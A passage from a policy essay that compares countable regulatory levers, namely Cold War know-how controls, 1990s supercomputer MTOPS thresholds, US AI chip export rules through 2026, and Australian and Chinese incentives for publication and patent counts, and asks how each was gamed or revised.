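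I think the lack of users explains more than the lack of money, and the users stayed away mainly because the list did not help with individual cases. That gives some support to the view that know-how is hard to list, but secrecy may have kept the list vague, since some officials thought a sufficiently specific one would have to be classified. Entries for ordinary products also went out of date. The list still treated some microprocessors as critical at performance levels that the Commerce Department no longer controlled. A compute threshold becomes outdated in a similar way as chips and algorithms improve.

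Controls on know-how continued despite the list. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral crashed after lift-off, and Loral's engineers helped the Chinese find out why. American authorities charged that this help could improve Chinese missiles, and Loral settled for a $20 million fine. Congress then reclassified all commercial satellites as munitions, which put a whole class of products under stricter rules even though the alleged harm had come from engineers' advice.

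The Biden administration's 2022 chip export rules are closer to what Bucy wanted. They restrict "US persons" from supporting Chinese chip factories whose technology exceeds certain thresholds. Krige and Daniels see this as a continuation of the 1970s know-how policy. As in the AI laws, a technical threshold, here for the factory, determines when the rules apply, while the restrictions cover people and the help they give.

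Nobody can say with much confidence how well either kind of control worked. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy who also took part in the roundtable, points out that judging this would require knowing what would have happened without the controls. The number of refused licences is a poor guide. Two legal scholars suggested in 1967 that exporters applied only when they were reasonably sure of approval, so strict controls could produce very few refusals.

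### Controlling know-how means controlling people

Limits on know-how, unlike limits on machines, restrict what engineers can say. The Bucy task force was already worried about American consultants who helped set up factories in communist countries, foreign citizens who trained in American laboratories, and scientific exchanges between governments. It acknowledged that consultants might not know the law applied to them and that the government might never find out.

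Under American rules, giving controlled information to a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States. A professor in Ohio who explains a controlled process to a foreign student may need a licence. The rules cover unclassified information and apply to people who have never held a security clearance. Wellerstein calls the system the largest apparatus of formal censorship in the United States.

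Scientists resisted extending these controls to their work. A 1985 Physics Today editorial, *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, dates the debate over restraints on scientific communication to the Bucy report. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, found that a significant amount of technology had leaked to the Soviet Union by many routes, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little.

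President Reagan largely adopted the panel's position in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985), covers federally funded research at universities, colleges and laboratories. It defines *fundamental research* as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Industrial design and production fall outside the definition because companies usually keep the results private. The products of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control, the government had to classify the work, and agencies had to consider whether classification was needed before awarding a grant.

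The directive replaced a difficult question, how much a piece of research would help an adversary, with two easier ones: whether the government has classified the work and whether researchers normally publish such results. An outsider can check both answers, though neither is a number. The directive also accepted that some useful knowledge would reach adversaries, on the grounds that American science depends on the free exchange of ideas.

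The directive's protection is incomplete. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that the directive and the memorandum sent with it left a loophole for further control. The directive makes an exception for restrictions in "applicable U.S. Statutes", and export control law is a statute. The directive also warned that universities might become a more serious source of leaks as they worked more closely with government and industry.

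The dispute over research gives governments a good reason, besides ease of measurement, to favour countable levers. Inspecting shipments of machines interferes with trade, whereas inspecting conversations interferes with teaching, publication and people's choice of colleagues.

### How far know-how resists copying

Research on *tacit knowledge*, skill that people acquire through practice and cannot fully put into words, supports the view that know-how is hard to pass on. The chemist Michael Polanyi developed the idea in mid-twentieth-century Britain, partly to argue against state planning of science, since the state could never possess scientists' most important knowledge if that knowledge was personal.

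In 1995 Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi published a well-known study of tacit knowledge in nuclear weapons design, which they summarised in The Independent. Physicists on the Manhattan Project expected trouble producing the uranium and plutonium but not designing the bomb. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised Edward Teller not to join the design laboratory at Los Alamos because the work would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

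Dennis draws on this and related research in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013). At the height of the Cold War, the United States had only about 50 experienced weapons designers, and it took roughly ten years to train an excellent astrophysicist to that level. When the government opened a second laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers had access to all of Los Alamos's written knowledge, but their first two tests failed. One explosion was too weak to knock down the tower that held the device. The Soviet Union had detailed plans from the spy Klaus Fuchs and still took four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project.

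These examples don't isolate the effect of tacit knowledge as well as they seem to. Livermore's designers tried new designs and unfamiliar materials, which might have failed for experienced designers too. The Soviet Union had to build an entire nuclear industry, and that takes years however skilled the designers are.

Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes contrary evidence from an American study, the Nth Country Experiment. Livermore asked three physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources, and by 1967 they had produced a credible design. They did not have to make the plutonium or build the device, so the experiment is better evidence about design than about manufacturing. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a weapons programme but makes it slower, costlier and more prone to early failures.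 Slowing a programme in this way is close to Bucy's aim of preserving lead time.

Tacit knowledge can also become less important as engineers build it into equipment. PCR, a method of copying DNA, once depended on each laboratory having a technician with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine that does the work. A government that wants to control the technique would then do better to watch the machines than the technicians. Revill and Jefferson (2023) argue that information technology has also partly lowered the barrier of tacit knowledge in biology.

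The nuclear cases are a poor guide to software. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of explicit knowledge as whatever people can put into words or symbols and so store and copy. The definition includes computer files, and a trained AI model is such a file. Unlike stolen bomb plans, which the thief must still turn into a bomb, a stolen model is the finished product, and running it takes only suitable chips and enough skill.

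Through distillation, a customer who buys ordinary access to a model can acquire some of the capability that the panels expected to pass only through teaching. This further weakens Bucy's ranking. But the customer does not learn how to train a better model than the original. If today's AI researchers have tacit skills comparable to those of weapons designers, those skills are most likely to matter in training that better model.

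## Limits on computing power, from 1990s supercomputers to AI chips

The Bucy report argued for controlling know-how, but it had little effect on US computer controls. Exporters still needed a licence for machines above a certain speed, and since 2022 the United States has applied the same idea to AI chips. Officials have revised these thresholds repeatedly, so their history is a useful record of what happens to a countable lever after a government adopts it.

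### A speed limit that followed the market

In the 1990s the US government measured computing power in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. In 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports. Western Europe and Japan, in tier 1, could buy American computers without a licence, while Iran, Iraq and Libya, in tier 4, could buy almost no fast ones. Most of the argument was over tier 3, which had about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel.

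| Date | Speed above which an export to tier 3 needed a licence |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| Just before August 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years for civilian buyers, doubling about every 15 months. It rose 95-fold for military buyers, because in August 2000 the government stopped holding them to a lower limit than civilian buyers.

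Officials chose the 28,000 MTOPS limit based on what computer makers were about to sell. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), the fastest mass-market processor that August had a rating between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. The industry expected a 6,100 MTOPS processor in the autumn and, early in 2001, an eight-processor machine with a rating of 26,000. The administration set the limit just above that machine's rating, reasoning that nobody could control products that factories made by the tens of thousands a month.

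In a law for the 1998 fiscal year, Congress required the President to report on every military use of computers whose performance fell between the old limit and the new one, and on what those uses would mean for national security. The August 2000 report mentioned 22 military applications, while a study for the Defense and Commerce departments had identified 172 that ran on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS.

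Two years later, Defense officials told GAO that the administration had based the figure of 190,000 on the market and on what it thought it could control. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that machines at or below that speed met 98 per cent of the Pentagon's military computing needs. The threshold had begun as a proxy for military danger, but by 2002 it mostly reflected what the government still hoped to keep out of foreign hands.

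Such a limit is defensible, since refusing to sell what a buyer can get elsewhere only hurts the exporter. But the market forecast behind the 2002 increase was wrong. An industry coalition had asked for the change, and the President's report named ten companies that would be selling machines of about 190,000 MTOPS early that year. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making one. Commerce had not formally studied foreign supply, and its senior officials said they lacked the resources to do so. There was also little sign of lost business, since in 2001 the department approved all but one of the 16 licence applications it received for machines of 85,000 MTOPS or more.

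This fits the suspicion that a numerical limit gives lobbyists an exact target. It also shows how much an agency with few analysts of its own depends on the companies it regulates, which would be true even if the rule had no numbers.

### Clusters and the skill to run them

The limits applied to single machines, but buyers could link ordinary computers over a network to share one large calculation, an arrangement called a *cluster*. In December 2000, when the limit was 28,000 MTOPS, GAO reported that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. On paper, a dozen of the new 6,100 MTOPS processors would add up to that, and none of them would have needed a license. An analysis by the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

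Experts in government and industry also told GAO that MTOPS had become an outdated and invalid way to rate even one machine. The figure depended mainly on the processor's clock speed and left out how quickly a computer could fetch data from memory or move it between components. At a meeting in 1997, officials, academics and industry representatives had already found that real performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two, which is more than the difference between a limit of 20,000 MTOPS and one of 28,000.

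The government kept using MTOPS anyway. This looks like the attachment to a familiar number that premise 2 predicts, but the law was also an obstacle. Commerce Secretary Donald Evans wrote to GAO in July 2002 that replacing or abolishing the measure would require a change in statute. By 2023, the rules instead rated general-purpose computers by "adjusted peak performance", in weighted trillions of operations per second.

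Officials at the Los Alamos laboratory said that people all over the world, including in China and India, knew how to build clusters, but that running one was harder than building it. Staff had to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move data between the computer, its disks, the network and the archive. Manufacturers supplied software that automated much of this work on their own machines, but staff did it by hand on a home-made cluster. Once the parts were freely available, skilled people were the bottleneck, much as the Bucy panels would have expected.

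In 2000, GAO treated clusters as proof that the controls were ineffective. In 2002, it objected to the higher limit partly because countries of concern could now buy machines that they had struggled to assemble themselves. It cited a Defense Department analysis which concluded that a cluster could not match a single high-performance computer. The State Department still maintained that clusters made control futile. If the limits imposed delay and extra labour without keeping the capability out of reach, both GAO reports can be right about the facts, but GAO overstated its case in 2000 when it called the controls ineffective.

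Nobody knew how long the delay was. Researchers working on the 1998 study for the Defense and Commerce Departments asked American security agencies which countries could use fast computers productively, and for what, but received few answers. Presidents revised the limit seven times between 1993 and January 2002. In that time, the Defense Department never completed the assessments that would have addressed this question, although Congress and the department's own directive called for them.

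This is close to the crowding out that premise 4 requires, because the number got regular attention and the question about skill did not. But GAO doesn't show that anyone moved staff from one to the other. The Defense agency responsible for the military part of the President's report said it lacked the resources to do its own review, so the question might have gone unanswered even if there had been no limit to revise.

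### What is different about AI chips

AI chips differ from the computers of 2000 in several ways besides speed, and most of these differences make the chips easier to control. The history of MTOPS is therefore a weaker reason to expect today's limits to fail.

The fast computers of 2000 used much the same processors as office computers, so a buyer could substitute a room full of ordinary machines. Office computers are a poor substitute for AI chips, because training a large model requires a huge number of simple operations and very fast connections between processors. The supply of AI chips is also far more concentrated. The President's 2001 report listed ten makers of powerful servers in the United States, France, Germany and Japan, whereas one company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all the most advanced AI chips.

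The quantities also differ. A weapons laboratory could do valuable work with one machine, and in one year the United States received 16 applications for the fastest class of machine. Meta used 16,384 chips to train a single model. A buyer who obtains a few hundred chips against the rules gains something but still cannot compete with Meta.

Clustering, once a way around the limits of the 1990s, is now how every AI developer works. A limit on the speed of one chip is therefore incomplete unless regulators also consider how many chips a buyer can put together.

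Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the general case for this lever in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that compute is *detectable*, because a large training run needs a data centre full of chips and a great deal of electricity. It is *excludable*, because a supplier can refuse to deliver chips, while nobody can take back a published algorithm. It is *quantifiable*, because chips can be counted and their speeds are known. The supply chain is also concentrated enough that a few governments can influence most of it.

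Know-how does badly on nearly all of these criteria. An engineer's skill has no serial number and moves with the engineer to a new employer. The argument also answers premise 2 well, because it justifies choosing chips without reference to officials' careers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues do not think the lever works for everything. They warn that controls on compute could invade privacy and concentrate power, and that better algorithms and hardware will weaken the controls. They would restrict large-scale computing but not ordinary users.

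These properties explain why a government can regulate chips, but not how much safer regulation makes the world. Excludability can also weaken over time, because a country that cannot buy chips has a strong reason to learn to make them.

### How to rate a chip

American export rules rate chips by *total processing performance*, or TPP. In simplified form:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

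Chips can usually perform about twice as many operations a second if each number is half as long. TPP multiplies the speed by the length of the numbers, which cancels this out, so a designer cannot lower the rating by quoting the speed for a different format. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Both give a TPP of about 15,800.

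The rules also use *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The table uses Nvidia's published speeds, excluding the effect of a shortcut for skipping zeros that doubles the figures in some brochures. It assumes that the H20 and H200 use the same 814 mm² piece of silicon as the older H100.

| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density |
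|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 |

One H200 performs roughly 5,000 times as many operations a second as a computer at the 2002 limit, although the two measures count different kinds of operation.

Even this count had to be clarified before exporters could use it. The first version of the rules multiplied bits by operations in much the same way, but companies complained that the number of operations could be calculated in several ways. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses such exports, agreed and wrote a stricter definition.

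### Four years of revisions

| Rule | Main change | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for fast chips with fast connections | China's access to chips for training military AI |
| October 2023 | Limits on TPP and performance density; more countries | Chips just outside the first limits; purchases through third countries |
| January 2025 (never enforced) | Worldwide licensing with country quotas | Diversion, and the growth of large AI data centres abroad |
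| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for China below a TPP of 21,000 | Lost sales, in the government's view |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that rent out chips; five more countries | Remote use by Chinese companies |

The October 2022 limits applied to chips with a rating of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100 met both conditions. Nvidia then brought out the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, so Chinese companies could buy it without a licence. This was a legal and quite open example of Goodhart's adversarial case. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training AI models as the controlled ones.

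The 2023 rule dropped the connection speed criterion and controlled any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. With that limit alone, buyers could have got the same power from a larger number of smaller chips. If a designer divided an 800 mm² chip with a TPP of 6,000 into three, each piece would have a TPP of 2,000, well below the limit, but its performance density would still be 7.5. The rule also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so all three pieces would need a licence.

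A lower tier covered somewhat weaker data-centre chips, which exporters could send to China only after notifying the bureau and waiting 25 days for objections. The H20 fell just short of this tier, which began at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and at 1,600 for those with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. It is slow at training, but it reads its memory faster than the H100, and memory speed largely determines how quickly a chip can generate a model's answers. Limits on TPP therefore restrained training more than inference. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence.

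The diffusion rule of January 2025 relied on counting more than any other rule. It required licences worldwide for the most advanced chips and placed controls on the parameter files of closed models, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes. Close allies were largely exempt. Most other countries would each have had a quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, enough for about 50,000 chips like the H200.

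Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the diffusion rule. That month, amid protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Nobody can say whether the rule's quotas would have worked, but their withdrawal left exporters unsure which older requirements still applied. As late as May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had to explain that chips for subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed a licence and that this requirement predated the rule.

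The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) made sales to China easier. Officials consider each application on its merits, instead of presuming they will refuse it, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Earlier rules had not limited memory bandwidth, which had made the H20 attractive.

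Officials seem to have started with particular products and then chosen the figure of 21,000 to fit them. The rule names two chips as examples, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, and AMD's published speed gives the MI325X a TPP of about 20,900. Officials seem to have chosen the limit in 2000 the same way, setting it at 28,000 MTOPS, just above a 26,000 MTOPS machine.

An exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay any American order. For each type of chip, it may ship at most half as many to China as it ships to American customers, so the limit rises with its American sales. An independent American laboratory must also test samples before each shipment leaves.

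None of these limits stopped a Chinese company from renting chips in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security knew this by October 2023, when it asked cloud companies to comment on possible rules, but it did not act until November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre in the world that supplies large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters or parents in China and certain other countries. It also extends the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts chips bound for companies there with American headquarters or parents if the shipper files reports.

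"Large" means more than 12 million TPP in a data centre or a group of linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H200 chips reach that total. At 40 per cent of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, they would need about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for AI models, and more than ten years for 10²⁶. The limit is therefore low enough to hinder the training of the largest models. It probably constrains the everyday use of finished models less, since that needs fewer chips in one place.

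Officials have corrected these limits faster than they corrected MTOPS. They closed the gap in connection speeds within about a year and the gap for rented chips in three years. According to Premise 2, officials will keep a failing count when better options are available, but the record on AI chips supports this weakly at best.

The repairs have also made the lever less purely countable. As with the state laws on AI, a number determines who is covered, but much of the rest depends on judgement. The 2023 rule exempts many chips that companies neither design nor market for data centres, so officials have to interpret advertising. The 2026 rule exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, and depends on what a seller knows about a customer's plans.

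### Estimates of what the limits achieve

In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds of the research firm Rhodium Group try to estimate how much the choice of policy matters. They compare the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms, at home or by remote access.

In one scenario, President Trump makes deals with China and channels Chinese demand through large American cloud companies. In the other, the government enforces the controls strictly and withdraws the H200 licences. The results depend heavily on how quickly China can expand its own chip production.

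| Scenario | US advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese production grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

These estimates are uncertain, and Goujon and Reynolds think a muddled path between the two is most likely. Strict enforcement would more than triple the American advantage in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly, but the gain would be much smaller if it grows quickly. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, and others have argued that tighter controls would push China towards self-reliance faster. If they are right, strict enforcement makes fast growth in Chinese production more likely, so a comparison within one column overstates the benefit of enforcement.

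A ratio of computing power is easier to interpret when converted, roughly, into time. If Chinese developers had equally good methods and increased their compute fourfold each year, as the leading developers have, a 17-fold disadvantage would put them about two years behind, a fivefold one 14 months, and a threefold one less than 10 months. The Bucy task force wanted controls only to preserve this kind of lead. The conversion leaves out differences in skill, which could lengthen or shorten the lead considerably.

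### Finding out where the chips are

Both scenarios assume that the United States first deals with smuggling and unregulated remote access. It has found this difficult since the days of MTOPS. Licences for fast computers typically specified where the machine had to stay and what the buyer could use it for, and American officials were supposed to visit and check. The Chinese government decided when they could visit. By January 2002 more than 700 visits in China were outstanding, according to GAO.

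Chips are easy to count when they leave a factory or cross a border. It is harder to know where they are a year later, or who is using them over the internet. The 2026 rules leave much of this tracking to companies. Exporters certify their own sales figures, data centres screen their customers, and chip factories check who owns the firms that send them designs. The bureau promises to check the certifications, but it also expected the January rule alone to bring about 100 more licence applications a year.

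Companies that profit from a sale have little reason to look hard for grounds to cancel it. A bureau with too few investigators would have to accept much of what they say without checking it, as the Commerce Department did with the computer industry's claims in 2001.

Enforcement can also fail for lack of will. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the bureau. The department added Megaspeed and six other firms to its list of restricted companies on November 23, after the reports became public. If the accounts are accurate, the delay came from deciding whether to act, not from the limits themselves, since anyone could calculate the chips' TPP.

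The department was not the main force behind the latest tightening, either. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

### Capability that travels without chips

OpenAI and Anthropic have accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling their models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but both companies' terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

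How much distillation matters for chip limits depends on how much of China's progress it explains. If it explains most of that progress, the limits leave the most important route open, because a model's answers cross borders as text. But heavy distillation could also be a sign that the limits are working, since a company short of chips has more reason to look for methods that need less computing power. The accusations don't show which explanation is closer to the truth.

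Counting questions does little to stop a rival from collecting training data from an American company's AI model. The company can see how many questions each customer asks, but a large business with ordinary needs may ask as many as the rival. Telling them apart takes someone who understands what the questions are for.

### A limit with a price

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell the H200 and MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. The two companies had already agreed in August 2025 to hand over 15 per cent of their revenue from weaker chips, including the H20.

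The official explanations differ in emphasis. In a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, said that controls "should evolve with changes in technology" and that the sales would strengthen American technology. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, Trump said the policy would support jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers.

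Technical progress explains part of the change but probably not all of it. After the 2023 rule, the best data-centre chip that Nvidia could sell in China without a licence was the H20, which had about 15 per cent of the H100's TPP. By January 2026 Nvidia was selling the B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, and the H200 has 44 per cent of that. A government that only wanted to keep China equally far behind the best American chips would have chosen a figure lower than 21,000. However, the H200 still needs a licence, which the H20 at first did not.

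A numerical limit suits this kind of bargain because a company can calculate what each change is worth. A 25 per cent fee on sales of $10 billion brings the government $2.5 billion. Officials who later want to tighten the limit for security reasons also have to explain the lost revenue.

Governments can also bargain over vaguer permissions. In the 1990s they could have demanded concessions for letting engineers advise a foreign rocket programme, but it would have been hard to agree on what the advice was worth, or to check afterwards that the engineers had given no more than the government had allowed.

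The fee has not stopped the government from tightening some controls. The Treasury helped write the November rule on remote access, which will probably reduce American chip companies' sales. But the rule left the H200 licences in place. Withdrawing them is one of the steps that distinguish Rhodium Group's strict scenario from its other one.

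## What science funding shows about paying for what is counted

Databases record nearly every scientific paper and patent with its date, its authors and the later work that cites it. Several governments have tied funding to counts of this output and later changed the terms, so researchers can compare what people produced before and after. Few other policy areas have such a good record of how people respond when their funding depends on a count.

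### Australia's publication formula

In 1995 the Australian government added publications to the formula that divided research money among universities. An article counted the same in any refereed journal, and a book counted as five articles. Butler (2004) calculated in *What Happens When Funding Is Linked to Publication Counts?* that an article earned its university about A$3,300 in 2002, up from A$761 in 1996. The 2002 figure comes from dividing A$88.9 million among 26,877 publication units.

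Butler sorted the journals in a large scientific database into four groups by how often other papers cited their articles. Between 1989–93 and 1996–2000, Australian universities' share of the world's papers rose by 28 per cent in the most cited group, 15 per cent in the next and 55 per cent in the third, and it doubled in the least cited group.

The formula did not cover hospitals, government agencies or the national research organisation CSIRO, and they showed no such turning point. New universities accounted for less than a third of the growth, and staff numbers rose no faster than before. This is fairly good evidence that the formula raised output, although universities were still adjusting to a large reorganisation in 1988.

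The formula's effect on research quality is disputed. Butler, in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, reported that Australia fell from sixth to tenth among 11 OECD countries in citation impact between 1988 and 1993. The formula can't explain that fall, because universities only began reporting their publications in 1993. Later critics argued that the quality of Australian research rose after the formula was introduced. *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* also rejects a claim that Norway got better results by taking the quality of publications into account, arguing that the evidence offered for the claim contradicts it.

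Averages may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose a university publishes 100 papers in the most cited journals and 50 in the least cited. If both numbers grow at the rates Butler found, they become 128 and 100. The university now publishes more papers in the most cited journals, but their share of the total falls from 67 to 56 per cent. Whether the formula did harm depends on how the staff would otherwise have used the time they spent on the weaker papers, and the database does not record that.

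In 1999 the government proposed to drop publications from the formula, because counting them seemed to have increased volume at the expense of quality. The universities objected and the government gave way. Publications were supposed to determine about 10 per cent of the main research grant, but they determined a larger share at more than half the universities, and over 40 per cent at one. Officials wanted to abandon the failing count and the institutions that earned money from it kept it in place, whereas under Premise 2 we would expect officials to cling to it. Central Queensland, one of the smaller institutions, later complained that collecting and checking the figures cost more than they brought in.

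### Cash for papers in China

Chinese universities paid researchers directly, and paid far more. In about 1990, the physics department at Nanjing University began paying $25 for each paper in an internationally indexed journal. Nanjing then led the national ranking for such papers seven years in a row, and other universities copied its payments.

Quan, Chen and Shu collected 168 reward policies from 100 universities for *Publish or impoverish* (2017). By 2016 the average payment for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* was almost $44,000, and the highest was $165,000. A professor's average salary was about $8,600 a year, adjusted for purchasing power. One professor at Heilongjiang University published 279 papers in a single crystallography journal, mostly reports of new crystal structures, and collected more than half of the rewards the university paid between 2004 and 2009.

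Universities commonly paid a flat rate per article at first, but most later policies based the payment on the journal's rank. In 2002, Zhejiang University paid $525 for an article in any of four modest library science journals and $6,000 for one in *Nature*. In 2015, it paid nothing for articles in those four journals and $45,000 for one in *Nature*. This change removed the incentive to publish in weak journals, though a journal's rank is a poor guide to the quality of any one paper.

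Quan and colleagues credit the rewards with helping to increase China's output, but they did not test this. Between 1995 and 2013, the country's internationally indexed papers rose from about 13,000 to 232,000 a year, while its spending on research and development rose from $5 billion to $178 billion. The increased spending could have produced much of the growth in papers without any rewards.

There was also a respectable argument for counting. *China's Research Evaluation Reform* (Shu, Liu and Larivière, 2022) reports that many Chinese scholars thought publication counts were fairer than peer review, where they expected personal connections and seniority to decide the result. This fits well with Porter's account of numbers as a response to distrust, except that here the people being assessed wanted the numbers too.

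In February 2020 two Chinese ministries told universities to stop paying cash rewards for papers (Nature Index, *China bans cash rewards for publishing papers*, 2020). Some universities replaced the cash with points for each paper, which staff could convert into salary at the end of the year. The education ministry kept using publication indicators to select universities for its main funding programme. After two years, academics told Times Higher Education that little had changed (*China’s promised research reform ‘little more than PR exercise’*). In 2024 two universities still paid teams 1 million yuan each, about $138,000, for papers in *Nature* (Zou, *1m yuan rewards for papers in top journal spark debate*, 2024).

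Chinese science meanwhile improved, but retractions also rose. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) shows annual output more than doubling between 2018 and 2025, from about 604,000 publications to 1.31 million. Citations to papers without foreign co-authors rose from 15 per cent below the world average to roughly level with it. *Mapping retracted articles and exploring regional differences in China, 2012–2023* counts between 253 and 325 retractions a year up to 2018, and 5,668 in 2023. The number of retractions depends partly on the number of papers, and also on how hard publishers look for fraud. Rewards, funding, competence and cheating grew together, and these national totals cannot separate their effects.

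### Subsidised patents

Patent subsidies make a better test because Chinese provinces introduced them at different times and on different terms. Shanghai began in 1999, and 29 of 30 provinces had a programme by 2007. Some provinces paid the filing or examination fee. Others paid a reward only for granted patents, which ought to discourage worthless applications.

Dang and Motohashi (2015), in *Patent statistics*, matched patents to survey data on large and medium-sized firms and found that the subsidies raised patent counts by more than 30 per cent. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that the subsidies raised a typical firm's applications by 23 per cent and its granted patents by 26 per cent. They had expected grants to rise less than applications, because examiners would reject many of the extra applications.

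Applicants had found that they could satisfy the examiners by narrowing their patents' *claims*, which define what a patent protects. Each added detail narrows a claim. A claim to "a lamp" would cover every lamp, but specifying a brass switch and a folding arm makes the claim easier to get past an examiner and easier for a competitor to avoid. Dang and Motohashi counted the nouns in the claims to measure narrowness, and found that rewards for granted patents encouraged narrower claims. The patents met the legal standard, but many were worth less. Patent counts still rose and fell with firms' research spending and financial results, so they had not become meaningless.

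Lin, Wu and Wu (2021) reached a more favourable result in *Could government lead the way?*, using provincial data from 1995 to 2010. After provinces introduced subsidies, their patents received more citations, contained more claims and named more inventors. These benefits faded with time. The evidence on economic value was inconclusive, judged by whether applicants withdrew applications and whether owners paid to renew patents. The two results can both be right, because a patent may contain many claims that are all narrow. Citations are the most persuasive of the three measures, since an applicant can easily add a claim or a colleague's name.

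China's largest subsidy programme for industrial innovation, InnoCom, created a market in patents. *Losses from Trade* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2022) finds that the programme appears to have raised the number of patents and lowered their quality. Firms that did not qualify for the subsidy could produce weak patents and sell them to firms that did.

In 2021 the government ordered local authorities to end subsidies for patent applications by June of that year and rewards for granted patents by 2025, according to China IP Law Update. Shanghai's programme had begun more than twenty years earlier. The number of patents granted fell by 16 per cent in 2025, but the National Law Review's *CNIPA Releases 2025 Statistics* (2026) lists other possible causes, including a crackdown on irregular applications and stricter examination of minor inventions. The fall is therefore a poor measure of how many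 patents had existed only for the money.

### A budget target and young scientists

A funder can also fixate on its own spending. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, from about $13.6 billion in the 1998 fiscal year to about $27 billion in 2003. Universities hired researchers and built laboratories. The budget then stayed roughly flat while inflation reduced its value, and the success rate of grant applications fell from about 30 per cent to about 20 per cent within a few years.

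When an agency's budget suddenly stops growing, its money for new grants can fall sharply, because most of the budget is already committed to earlier grants. If an agency spends $400 million a year on four-year grants and a quarter of them expire each year, that frees $100 million for new grants. Budget growth of 15 per cent adds another $60 million. If the budget then stops growing, the agency has only about $100 million for new grants, a fall of more than a third without any cut in the total. Scientists who have never held a grant are the most exposed.

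But young researchers had been losing ground for much longer. In 1983, 18 per cent of the scientists leading projects on the NIH's standard research grant were 36 or younger. By 2010 only 3 per cent were, as Ronald Daniels, then president of Johns Hopkins University, pointed out in *A Generation at Risk* (2015). The decline began before the doubling, which did not reverse it. Newcomers' prospects could worsen even with twice as much money, because a budget total doesn't show who gets the grants or whether the growth will last.

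### Funding people instead of projects

In the 1990s the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American foundation, funded scientists for five years at a time, usually with at least one renewal, and let them change direction. NIH grants typically ran for three to five years and paid for a project the applicant had described in advance. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared 73 scientists the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career awards and relied mostly on NIH grants.

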